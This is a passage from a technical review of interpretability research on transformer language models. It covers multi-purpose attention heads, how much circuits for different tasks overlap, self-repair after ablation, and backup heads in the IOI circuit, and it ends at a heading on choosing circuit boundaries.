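In Falcon-H1-1.5B, H1's influence changed with the instruction. Its influence on H3 rose from 0.0107 for the path question to 0.0238 for the direct connection, while its influence on the later residual stream fell from 0.0446 to 0.0346.

Mohapatra and Bassett also measured each site's importance. They replaced the site's activation with an average and recorded how much the correct answer's lead dropped. In four models, the pattern of influence changed more between tasks than the pattern of importance. But at least 97.8% of the squared size of the importance pattern came from the residual-stream site. When they compared only the heads, importance changed more than influence in two of the four models.

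To study what the heads respond to, they kept the prompt the same and added a vector to early activations, which switched the model from reading fact 1 to reading fact 2. This edit switched the answer on all 512 prompts where the two facts required different answers. Fact 2's share of H3's response rose by 97.1 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and 91.8 in Qwen3-14B. But restoring H3's original output reversed less than 2% of the edit's effect on the answer, so this head contributed little by itself.

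Knowing the task also helped to predict how H3 would respond to a change in H2. In Gemma, a linear map fitted to the model's current task had 53.6% less squared error than an average of the maps for the two tasks, but in Qwen it had only 5.0% less. Each map came from the same prompt as the response it predicted, so the experiment doesn't show whether such maps work on new prompts.

Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, studied contextual entrainment, the tendency of models to repeat earlier tokens even when they are irrelevant. After "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", for example, "Tokyo" becomes more likely. Earlier research by Niu and colleagues had attributed this to heads that are largely specific to each kind of relation. Zheng and Shi tested 19 kinds in Llama-3.1-8B. For each, they searched for the 80 heads, out of 1,024,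 whose removal best restored the right answer, and they ran another search over all the relations together. They measured

recovery = gain in the right answer's lead after ablation / lead lost to the distractor

Ablating the heads from the combined search gave an average recovery of 1.46, compared with 1.40 for the relation-specific sets. A value above 1 means the ablation did more than undo the distraction. Of the 80 heads from the combined search, 75 also appeared in at least one relation-specific set, but 19 random sets of the same size would include about 63 of them. The average overlap with a single relation's set is stronger evidence, at 32.8 heads compared with 6.25 expected by chance.

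The sets also contained useful heads outside this shared core. When Zheng and Shi excluded all 80 shared heads and took the next-best heads from searches over related relations, recovery was still 0.96. Each set worked best on the relation it was found for. An additive model with a general, a family and a relation-specific group of heads explained 57% of the variation in recovery, and letting the groups interact raised this only to 58%. These results fit a general mechanism with more specific parts around it better than they fit 19 separate circuits.

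### Splitting heads into finer units

If a head has several roles, researchers can try to describe its attention in terms of features. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, used sparse autoencoders to write the residual stream at the query as a sum of features fᵢ with strengths aᵢ, and at the key as a sum of features gⱼ with strengths bⱼ. The attention score then splits into pairs:

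score = Σ aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢᵀ W_QK gⱼ) + terms for biases and reconstruction errors

They also calculated how much each head contributes to a link between two features. If the source feature has direction v_s and strength a_s, and the target has direction v_t and strength a_t, a head's contribution is

a_s a_t (v_tᵀ W_OV v_s) × A(q, k)

Claude 3.5 Haiku attends to the right option in a multiple-choice question because features for "correct answer" at the key position raise the attention score, especially when features at the query position indicate that the model is about to answer such a question. Another prompt mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends with "Aunt Mary". The heads that retrieve "Sue" respond to two separate matches, one between "Mary" and "the token after Mary", and one between features for the names of aunts and uncles. Even on a single prompt, a head's attention can therefore have several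 independent causes.

Kamath and colleagues also found heads that detect whether a statement is correct. When the question is whether a banana is yellow, "concordance" heads attend from the colour to "banana". If the colour is red, "discordance" heads do so instead. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the heads' query inputs changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguished 18+5=23 from 18+6=23.

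The method explains individual attention scores, but how much a head attends to one position also depends on the scores at other positions. Researchers still have to look for the important competing scores by hand. The autoencoders' errors also hide some of the inputs.

Another approach is to replace the attention layer with many simpler units. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues first trained a wide layer of simple heads to imitate the original. They found some interpretable heads but could not overcome the training difficulties. They then trained multi-token transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Each feature moves information using its own learned mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. When they restricted every feature to one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and more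 of its features attended between unrelated tokens. Jermyn and colleagues took this as moderate evidence of attention superposition. Because these transcoders reuse the original attention patterns, they cannot explain how the patterns form.

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang et al., 2025) trains replacement attention layers that calculate their own attention patterns. The method, Lorsa, replaces the 32 heads in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B with about 32,000, of which 128 are active at each token. Each new head writes along a single direction, and groups of 128 heads share their QK weights. A Lorsa layer has eight times as many parameters as the layer it replaces.

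In the smaller Pythia-160M, Lorsa recovered several known types of head, including induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence, and successor heads, which predict the next number. In Llama, it found heads for arithmetic. On the prompt "36+62=", three of them carry information about the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to last digits 4, 5 and 6, and one to last digits 6, 7 and 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. In an automated test, Lorsa heads were about as easy to interpret as autoencoder features, winning six comparisons, losing three and tying 15.

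About 25% of the Lorsa heads correspond to functions spread over several original heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) also reports that the pieces found by splitting attention weights usually span several heads. But these units depend on how each method divides the computation. One Lorsa head that predicts a repeated "you" draws almost equally on two original heads that are both already recognisable as induction heads. Luger and colleagues want an example of a function that is hard to interpret in any one head but clear when several are viewed together, and say that nobody has confirmed one in a real language model. On toy data, *Gated Attention Blocks* moved each spread-out function into a single modified head.

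### One general operation or several

A head with many uses may be performing one general operation on different inputs. The heads that copy names in IOI and colours in Colored Objects are an obvious example. Yang and colleagues' head could be writing the category of the expected answer, such as "cities" or "companies", and the concordance heads could be comparing any two things that ought to match. Even the large changes in Mohapatra and Bassett's experiment fit a head that always carries the requested fact, because their edit changed which fact was requested.

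Luger and colleagues examined this possibility in another head from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which earlier work had linked to multiple-choice answers. On ordinary text, the head also helps label sentiment and continue dialogue. Its activations form one continuous cloud, unlike those of the line-width head. Its OV circuit copies the attended token's content in each example they examined, and its QK circuit seems to match "relevant content" with "about to produce that content".

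They also projected the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and looked for features that ended up nearby. The closest ones represented other kinds of relevant content, although their directions had been almost perpendicular in the residual stream. In the same test on the line-width head, however, the features that interacted most strongly with a year feature were all about years. So the general-operation explanation is plausible for the answer-selection head but not for the line-width head.

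Luger and colleagues are not fully convinced even about the answer-selection head. They examined only a handful of examples, and "relevant content" is too vague to predict where the head will attend on new text. A precise description can also be incomplete. For another head, they wrote 185 sentences, each listing five cities as belonging to one country, although one city was foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended more strongly from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. But many examples from ordinary text did not clearly fit this rule, and some did not involve places.

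An attention head that Lorsa splits into many narrow units may still perform one general operation. Each Lorsa head writes along only one direction, so the method has to divide a broad copying operation into many pieces. He et al. list separate induction heads for "ve", last names and abbreviations, but these could all be parts of one operation.

*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) found a few "general-purpose" heads that, when adjusted, improved performance on several linguistic relations and language pairs. Even if such a head performs only one simple operation, it belongs to every circuit that uses that operation.

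## Overlap between the circuits of different tasks

If many circuits use the same general-purpose parts, circuits found for different tasks could be largely the same. The 78% overlap that Merullo and colleagues found between IOI and Colored Objects could mean that the shared heads carry out a procedure both tasks need, or that those heads are necessary for almost any task. To find out which, researchers have to compare tasks that have little in common and measure how removing one task's circuit affects performance on another.

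### Consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean expressions such as "true and (false or true)", IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects (CopyColors), and the easy and challenging sets of ARC, a collection of school science questions. In each of five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, they looked for circuits made of whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and circuits made of single MLP neurons. The models have 234 to 1,188 components and about 230,000 to 350,000 neurons.

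Li and Subramani first found a circuit for each of 1,000 examples of a task. A scoring method estimates how much each unit contributes to the answer, and the top 10% of units form the circuit Cᵢ of example i. The task's consensus circuit S contains every unit that appears in at least half of these circuits. Consistency is the share of an example's circuit that the consensus circuit covers, averaged over the examples:

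reuse = average of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

They then set the activations of the consensus circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. Removing many parts damages a model even if those parts have nothing to do with the task. For comparison, they therefore also removed a capacity-matched control, a random set from outside the circuit that is meant to have the same number of heads and MLP blocks:

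necessity = (accuracy without the control − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the full model

A circuit can be necessary for a task only because every task needs it. To measure specificity, Li and Subramani compared the damage from removing a task's own circuit with the damage from removing the others:

specificity gap for task A = drop in A without A's circuit − average drop in A without each of the other five circuits

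If the model's accuracy on addition drops by 60 points without the addition circuit and by an average of 58 points without another task's circuit, the gap is 2 points.

They repeated the experiments with two scoring methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). Both use gradients to estimate the effect of patching each unit.

| Units and scoring method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Specificity gap, zero ablation | Specificity gap, mean ablation |
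|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

Component circuits were consistent but hardly specific to their tasks. Removing another task's circuit usually did about as much damage as removing the task's own. Under RelP, the gap between the two was 5.4 points, but this came almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it was about 13 points. In the other three models it was between −1.0 and 1.1.

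Neuron circuits were much more specific, but varied between examples. If neurons had been picked at random, almost none would have recurred in half the examples, so even 3.9% reflects some regularity. But the consensus circuit leaves out more than 95% of the neurons that score highly on a typical example.

### What the component circuits share

Under EAP-IG, the component circuits of two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23. Switching the scoring method from EAP-IG to RelP therefore changed the circuit more than switching tasks under EAP-IG did.

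The tasks mostly share MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks, although MLP blocks make up only 4% of the model's components. The other three were attention heads, and Li and Subramani examined where they attend when the model is about to answer. One head sends 76% of its attention to the marker at the beginning of the text, a pattern known as an attention sink. Another attends mostly to the body of the prompt, especially to digits in addition problems, names in IOI and truth values in Boolean logic. The third divides its attention between the marker and the body, and attends to the answer labels in multiple-choice questions more than most heads do.

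Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP blocks, which explains some of the overlap. Its EAP-IG addition circuit consists of 24 of them and no heads, and the circuits for the other tasks are also mostly MLP blocks. Two sets of 23 blocks chosen at random from the 26 would have an overlap of about 0.8, so the circuits in this model can hardly differ when MLP blocks score higher than heads.

This also weakens the ablation tests. Removing 24 of a model's 26 MLP blocks probably disables it for any task, so a small specificity gap is weak evidence of how each task uses those blocks. The random control can't match the circuit's composition, because only two MLP blocks remain outside the circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit contains all 28 MLP blocks, which leaves none for the control. Some of the measured necessity may therefore reflect the importance of MLP blocks in general.

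Smaller circuits avoid some of these problems. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1% of components, the addition circuit was specific in most models. When they kept 5% or more, component circuits mostly lost their specificity.

They also tested whether the components that two tasks don't share are specific to one task. They kept only components that appeared in the circuit of every example, split each pair of circuits into a shared core and the components exclusive to each task, and removed each group separately. Removing the shared core did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the components exclusive to one task generally hurt other tasks at least as much as that task, but removing addition's exclusive components eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. At least one of the six tasks, addition, therefore seems to have a fairly distinct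 mechanism at the level of whole components.

### The same blocks with different connections

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) found much less overlap when they compared connections instead of components. They asked whether language models separate formal linguistic skills, such as grammar and word forms, from functional ones, such as reasoning and recalling facts, as some neuroscientists believe the human brain does.

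Their five formal tasks included subject-verb agreement and forming the plurals of invented words. The five functional tasks included IOI, Colored Objects and naming the capital of a country. In five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, they looked for the smallest set of top-scoring edges that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance on a task when all other edges carried activations from an altered prompt with a different answer. On average the circuits contained between 0.7% and 3% of a model's edges.

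The median overlap between two tasks was 0.11, which means that circuits of equal size share about a fifth of their edges. That is about ten times the overlap expected from two random circuits that each contain 2% of the edges. The median overlap was 0.15 between formal tasks and 0.11 both between functional tasks and between the two groups, so there was no sign of a common grammar circuit. Closely related tasks shared more. The circuits for naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country had an overlap of 0.43, while those for IOI, Colored Objects and a task about tracking the contents of boxes had an average overlap of 0.27.

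Yet Hanna and colleagues found every MLP block in every circuit, and they call this shared network an MLP backbone. It runs through all the layers, so it can't consist only of early processing that every text needs. When they left the backbone out of the comparison, the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10. Two tasks can therefore use all the same MLP blocks but connect them in largely different ways, which a list of components would not show.

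Hanna and colleagues also built circuits from whole components. These circuits contained about a quarter of each model on average, but most pairs of tasks still overlapped little. This seems to conflict with Li and Subramani's result, though the proportion of MLP blocks may explain much of the difference. Llama-3 8B has 1,024 heads and 32 MLP blocks, so if a circuit contained a quarter of the model's components, about seven-eighths of them would be heads even if it included every MLP block.

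Overlap treats all edges as equally important. To allow for differences in importance, Hanna and colleagues also ran each circuit on the other tasks. If m is the full model's performance on a task, m₀ its performance with every activation taken from the altered prompt, and m_C the performance of the circuit, then

faithfulness = (m_C − m₀) / (m − m₀)

A circuit that preserved 85% of performance on its own task typically preserved very little on another. The median was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional ones, but only 0.01 to 0.05 between a formal task and a functional one. When Hanna and colleagues clustered the tasks by these scores, the formal tasks formed their own group, which they had not done when clustered by overlap. The separation was even clearer for circuits made of components or neurons. Circuits that share few parts can therefore still be related in what they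 can do. But the scores are imperfect, because a circuit can do better on another task merely by leaving out parts that work against the right answer.

Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, compared attention heads but not MLP blocks. They tested Gemma-9B on three tasks: detecting grammatical errors such as "that actresses", checking sums, and checking sums in short word problems. They measured how well a linear classifier could separate correct from incorrect examples using up to five dimensions of the final layer, rather than scoring the model's answers. They then looked for the smallest set of heads in which any ten were enough to restore at least a quarter of the accuracy lost without the most important layers.

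Chowdhary and colleagues ran the search 20 times. With a loose cutoff for how often the search had to select a head, grammar and arithmetic shared about 20% of their heads. With a stricter cutoff, they shared about 9%, and arithmetic and word problems shared about 10%. The most frequently selected heads hardly overlapped, and the researchers conclude that each task has its own "super-heads".

The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The selected heads varied between runs, which alone could reduce the overlap under a strict cutoff. Chowdhary and colleagues also report no test of whether removing one task's super-heads leaves the other tasks intact. They studied only one model, and a classifier may detect information that the model doesn't use. Still, the small overlap between heads is consistent with Hanna and colleagues' finding that the components circuits share are mostly MLP blocks.

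### Coarse units, polysemantic units or shared operations

One explanation for the overlap is that components are too large to show the differences between tasks. Each MLP block in Gemma 2 2B contains 9,216 neurons, so two tasks could use different neurons in the same block. The much larger specificity gap for neurons and the low overlap between edges both support this explanation.

The low overlap between neuron circuits is weaker evidence, because these circuits differ so much in size. In Gemma 2 2B, the consensus circuit for ARC Challenge contains about 170 neurons and the one for CopyColors about 6,900. Even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one, their overlap would be only 0.025. The neuron circuits also leave out attention, so they don't simply show the component circuits in more detail.

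A second explanation is that neurons are polysemantic. If superposition causes much of the damage to other tasks, circuits made of features should be more specific than circuits made of neurons. Li and Subramani tested this in Gemma 2 2B, using sparse autoencoders with about 16,000 features per layer, and found that feature circuits were no more specific. The average specificity gap was 28.3% of a task's original accuracy for feature circuits and 29.7% for neuron circuits. The feature circuits were about a tenth of the size, averaging 226 features compared with 2,242 neurons.

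This is evidence against polysemantic neurons as the main cause of the remaining damage, although it comes from one model. The autoencoders left up to 53% of the variance in a layer unexplained, and Li and Subramani did not ablate the unexplained part. Autoencoder features can also be polysemantic.

Features were only slightly more consistent than neurons, with an average reuse of 17.3% compared with 9.4%. Most of the difference came from addition, where reuse was 4% for neurons and 41% for features. Larger autoencoders did not increase reuse on any of the three tasks that Li and Subramani checked.

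Results on IOI suggest why a fixed list of features may not describe a task well. Removing the 256 features in the task's consensus circuit left accuracy at 100%. Removing the highest-scoring features of each example lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. Li and Subramani conclude that the common features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from example to example. The model may apply the same procedure to different names each time, but a circuit defined as a fixed set of features would still miss the features that matter most.

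The third explanation is that the tasks share operations. For example, CopyColors and both ARC tasks require the model to choose a letter. Under RelP, the component circuits for CopyColors had an overlap of 0.46 to 0.86 with those for the ARC tasks, which was more than the circuits for unrelated tasks generally had.

It can be hard to tell which operation two tasks share. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* describes eight heads in Pythia-410M that were important when the model answered yes or no to prompts containing different numbers of two symbols. Ablating these heads also reduced accuracy on a task in ordinary language that asked which of two claims had more reports supporting it. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers. The experiment can't show whether the heads weigh evidence in both tasks or only help to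 write "yes" or "no".

Each of the three explanations could be true of different parts of the same circuit. Removing a shared part only shows that both tasks need it, but patching between tasks could show whether it does the same job in each. For example, if a head copies the relevant word from the context in both tasks, and the prompts call for the same word, the head's output from one task should work in the other. Yang and colleagues ran this kind of test by patching between instruction prompts and example prompts.

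If the patch fails, researchers could divide the part into finer units and remove each task's units separately. If removing one task's units left the other task intact, coarse components would explain the original overlap. If the same small units still mattered to both tasks but had unrelated effects in each, polysemanticity would be a more likely explanation. Researchers could also measure how much removing the part harms predictions on ordinary text. A part whose removal ruins nearly all predictions probably serves a general function, so researchers learn little about a task by finding that part in its circuit.

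### Removing one ability without harming others

The overlap matters to anyone who wants to remove an ability from a model, such as knowledge of a dangerous subject, while leaving the rest intact. Ablating a whole component circuit usually harms other tasks about as much as the intended one. In the most favourable case in Li and Subramani's partition experiment, ablating only the components exclusive to addition still reduced accuracy on the other tasks by a quarter on average.

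Finer units reduce the side effects but don't eliminate them. When Li and Subramani removed a task's own neuron or feature circuit from Gemma 2 2B, addition lost all its accuracy, and CopyColors and the ARC tasks lost 55% to 72% of theirs. But all four tasks also lost an average of 26% to 31% of their accuracy when another task's circuit was removed. Some of this damage is unsurprising for the multiple-choice tasks, which resemble each other, but addition doesn't closely resemble any of the other five tasks.

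Removing more units to ensure that an ability is gone makes the intervention less selective. When Li and Subramani built neuron circuits from the top 30% of neurons per example instead of the top 10%, the average specificity gap fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points under EAP-IG and from 26.8 to 14.8 under RelP. Removing only the units that recur across examples can also fail to remove the ability at all. On IOI, the model kept its full accuracy.

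These figures come from ablations. An edit that slightly changes some weights could do less damage, but it could still affect other tasks that use the same weight matrix. Li and Subramani cite earlier evidence that edits are hard to target. In 2023, Hase and colleagues found that locating where a model stores a fact doesn't reliably indicate where to edit it, and Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues found that editing methods can have low specificity. Methods that change activations along a chosen direction may be more selective because they leave the rest of a component's output alone. Li and Subramani's results apply less directly to these methods, whose side effects would need separate tests.

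## Parts that take over when others are removed

Most evidence about circuits, including Li and Subramani's specificity gaps, comes from removing parts of a model and measuring what it loses. The results are easiest to interpret if the remaining parts behave as before, but in a transformer they often don't. Later components read a residual stream that no longer contains the removed part's output, and some of them change their own output in a way that compensates, which can make an important part look dispensable.

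### The spare heads in the IOI circuit

This problem appeared in the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues sorted its 26 heads into seven types. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. Previous token heads and induction heads also detect the repetition. A previous token head records at "went" that the previous word was "John", and an induction head at the second "John" attends to that record. Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes three name mover heads attend less to "John". They attend to "Mary" instead and copy it to the output. Two negative name movers also attend to "Mary" but lower its score.

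The circuit depends on detecting which name repeats, so a second mention of Mary should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence mentioned John instead.

Wang and colleagues then ablated all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the behaviour to collapse, because other heads had started to copy "Mary". They selected the eight heads with the largest direct influence after the ablation and called them backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these heads behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, one mostly copied the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

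### Taking over and letting go

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit falls when the layer is ablated and later layers can respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, though it ought to be at least as large because ablation also removes inputs that later layers may need.

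McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer at a time, replacing its output with its output on other prompts. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. In one example, layer 20 contributed more to the answer after they ablated attention layer 18. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP blocks normally lower the top answer's score, and they lowered it less after the ablation. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the model, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention did most of the restoring after early layers were ablated, but when the ablated layer was layer 23 of 32, nearly all of it came from the MLP blocks.

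A later part that stops counteracting a removed part is different from one that takes over its job. Suppose one part adds 1 to a logit and a later part reacts by subtracting 0.7. Removing the first part also removes the reaction, so the logit falls by only 0.3, as if another part had restored 0.7.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues explained one source of such reactions in *Copy Suppression* (2023). They studied how one of GPT-2 small's two negative name movers, head 7 in layer 10, behaves on ordinary web text. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again. The head attends to the "love" already in the text and lowers that word's score, which helps the right answer, "war". When they ablated everything the head does except this suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

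Ablating the name movers in IOI leaves the negative heads with less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later part's contribution to the logit difference changed, and found that the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total repair, rather than 39% of the effect lost by ablating the name movers.

The backup heads work differently. When the name movers are removed, the backups attend more to the name and copy it themselves. But they don't seem to detect the copied name in the residual stream. For most of them, removing the name's output direction from the change in their input made little difference to their response. They must rely on some other signal, which the experiments did not identify.

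### Repair by rescaling

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect outside narrow tasks. They replaced the output of single heads with outputs from unrelated text, in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, and measured

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head's direct effect falls from 0.5 to 0 and the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied between heads and, for the same head, from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head.

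Some of this repair involves no response from any head or neuron. Before the unembedding, a normalisation step divides the residual stream by a factor S, which is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so the new factor S′ is smaller and everything left in the stream counts for more:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

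Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. This is less than half the 0.5 loss expected from the direct effect, although every other part's output is unchanged. Rescaling multiplies all the logits, so how much it adds depends on the size of the quantity measured. For a logit difference of 3.56, as in IOI, the same 2% would add only 0.07.

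Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in Pythia-160M and examined the tokens where it mattered most. S/S′ was above 1 in 91% of these cases when they replaced the head's output with outputs from other text, and in all of them when they replaced it with zeros. They roughly estimate that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but elsewhere in the paper they give the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. Holding S fixed during the ablation removes the rescaling, so any remaining repair comes from parts that changed their output.

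Some of the remaining repair came from a few neurons that had been lowering the score of the correct token and lowered it less after the removal. In Llama-7B, the neuron that contributed most offset 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. Different neurons contributed on different text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of tokens.

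*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates three sources of repair. Ablating ten heads of GPT-2 XL produced 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.51 came from other parts contributing more. The rest came from copy suppression heads suppressing less and from normalisation. With twenty or more heads ablated, the extra contributions were at least twice as large as the effect of the copy suppression heads.

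### What single ablations miss

Redundancy can hide a part's role even if no other part changes its output to compensate for the removal. Suppose parts A and B both output 1 on the normal prompt and 0 on a corrupted prompt, which is altered so that it no longer supports the answer. If the model needs only one of them (an OR), removing either part alone changes nothing, but removing both destroys the behaviour. An analyst who tests one part at a time concludes that neither matters. If the model needs both (an AND), removing either one destroys the behaviour.

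Patching in the opposite direction gives the opposite result. Noising copies corrupted activations into a normal run, and denoising copies normal activations into a corrupted run. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes noising as a test of whether a part is necessary and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient. The last column of the table adds a third arrangement, in which B is a backup that outputs 1 only if the prompt supports the answer and A outputs 0. B therefore outputs 0 on the normal prompt.

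| Run | OR | AND | A with backup B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Normal, A corrupted | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Normal, B corrupted | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Normal, both corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, A restored | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted, B restored | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, both restored | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Noising one part at a time finds both parts of the AND and neither part of the OR, while denoising does the reverse. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that this holds for circuits built from such gates, and that both methods find parts whose effects add up. Since most automated searches rely on noising, they tend to miss part of every OR. For an OR of A and B, a search that permanently deletes one connection at a time will drop A because nothing changes. It will then keep B, which has become essential, and produce a circuit that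 is faithful but incomplete.

Using both noising and denoising still doesn't reveal a pure backup. Denoising finds the main component, A, but restoring the backup, B, to its normal value does nothing because that value is 0. B's role can be detected only by removing A and then B.

Testing every group of parts quickly becomes impractical as the groups get larger. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs. Pairs are not enough for IOI, because removing two name movers leaves the third in place. The three name movers and eight backups together are one of about nine quadrillion possible sets of eleven heads.

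Removing a known group of heads first and then testing each remaining head takes much less computation, in this case 141 further ablations. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses this approach. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone from the intact model placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 60% of the time, hardly better than chance. Ranking them by how much their importance grew after the name movers were removed raised this to 94%. The method requires the analyst to know the main heads already, and the analyst may have missed some of them because other heads took over when they were removed.

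### Corrections in an undamaged model

Some of what looks like repair may come from parts that already opposed each other before any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the angle between what successive layers write to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous one had written. The cosine similarity averaged about −0.2 and reached −0.4 for some pairs of layers. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

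Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of the first layer's contribution to check that the second layer was responding to it. Doubling the contribution made the second layer oppose it more. When they removed it completely, some layers, mostly early ones, wrote in the same direction as the missing contribution, which looks like self-repair. They caution that such a large change puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that this response may have a separate cause.

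The next layer cancelled some of the first layer's strongest output directions almost completely and reinforced others. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer writes several interpretations of a token and the next removes those that don't fit the context, but they did not test this. If they are right, ablating a layer also removes mistakes that the next layer would have corrected, so the loss in performance doesn't measure everything the layer wrote.

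This pattern is absent from GPT-2, so it cannot explain the backup heads in IOI. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) nevertheless makes a similar argument that the apparent repair in IOI is opposition already present in the intact model. It classifies all seven heads that followed its proposed law as counterweights.

### A learned function or a by-product

Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 learned to compensate for missing parts because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. But McGrath and colleagues found the same effect in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it, though it could still strengthen the effect in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training updates might occasionally break a part, which would favor networks that can work without it. Nobody seems to have tested this.

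Most of the self-repair explained so far looks like a by-product of other processes. Rescaling follows from the arithmetic of normalisation. Copy suppression lowers the intact model's loss, partly by reducing overconfidence, so training would favour it even if no part ever failed. Patrawala and colleagues found that the corrections between layers developed during pretraining, but pretraining can produce such corrections without selecting for robustness to ablation.

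The backup heads are harder to explain. Rushing and Nanda favour a hypothesis called iterative inference, in which each layer refines the current guess and several heads can do the same job. The output of the first head to do the job also signals that it is done, and without that signal, a later head does it instead. In support of this, they found that the backup heads began copying names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. They also found heads that contribute less when their own output is added to their input. But previous token heads and induction heads don't seem to have replacements, so the hypothesis can't apply to every head.

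There is also evidence that compensation is more than a general reaction to disturbance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared ablations with random disturbances of the same size in a vision model that is not a pure transformer, and found that compensation depended on what the removed block had computed. This result is equally consistent with iterative inference and a learned repair function. Without evidence that training rewards repair itself, the by-product explanation is simpler.

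### Whether backups belong to the circuit

Whether backup name movers belong to the circuit depends on what the circuit is supposed to explain. They contribute little to the score of "Mary" in the intact model, so an explanation of how that model answers IOI prompts could leave them out, but they are needed to explain what happens after an intervention. For example, deleting the three name movers to remove the ability would reduce the logit difference by only 5%. Negative name movers belong to the circuit in either case, because they change the score of "Mary" in the intact model.

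Whether a head counts as a "backup" also depends on the task. Rushing and Nanda report that the backup heads move names on some ordinary text without any ablation, so a circuit for a wider range of sentences might include them as regular members. Either way, they differ from the separate circuits described in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026), each of which is sufficient for a task without prior ablation.

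Researchers can often tolerate imperfect repair when they are looking for the main parts of a circuit. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few parts usually matter far more than the rest, so they stand out even if ablation understates their effect. The errors mostly affect parts of middling importance, where a difference in repair can determine whether a head falls above or below the cutoff.

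## Choosing where a circuit ends

Automatic methods for finding circuits need a cutoff, because many parts of a transformer affect any given output a little. These effects tend to shrink gradually, so the boundary of a circuit depends partly on how researchers look for it. If a few edges mattered a lot and the rest hardly at all, any reasonable cutoff would give the same circuit.

### How the main algorithms draw the boundary

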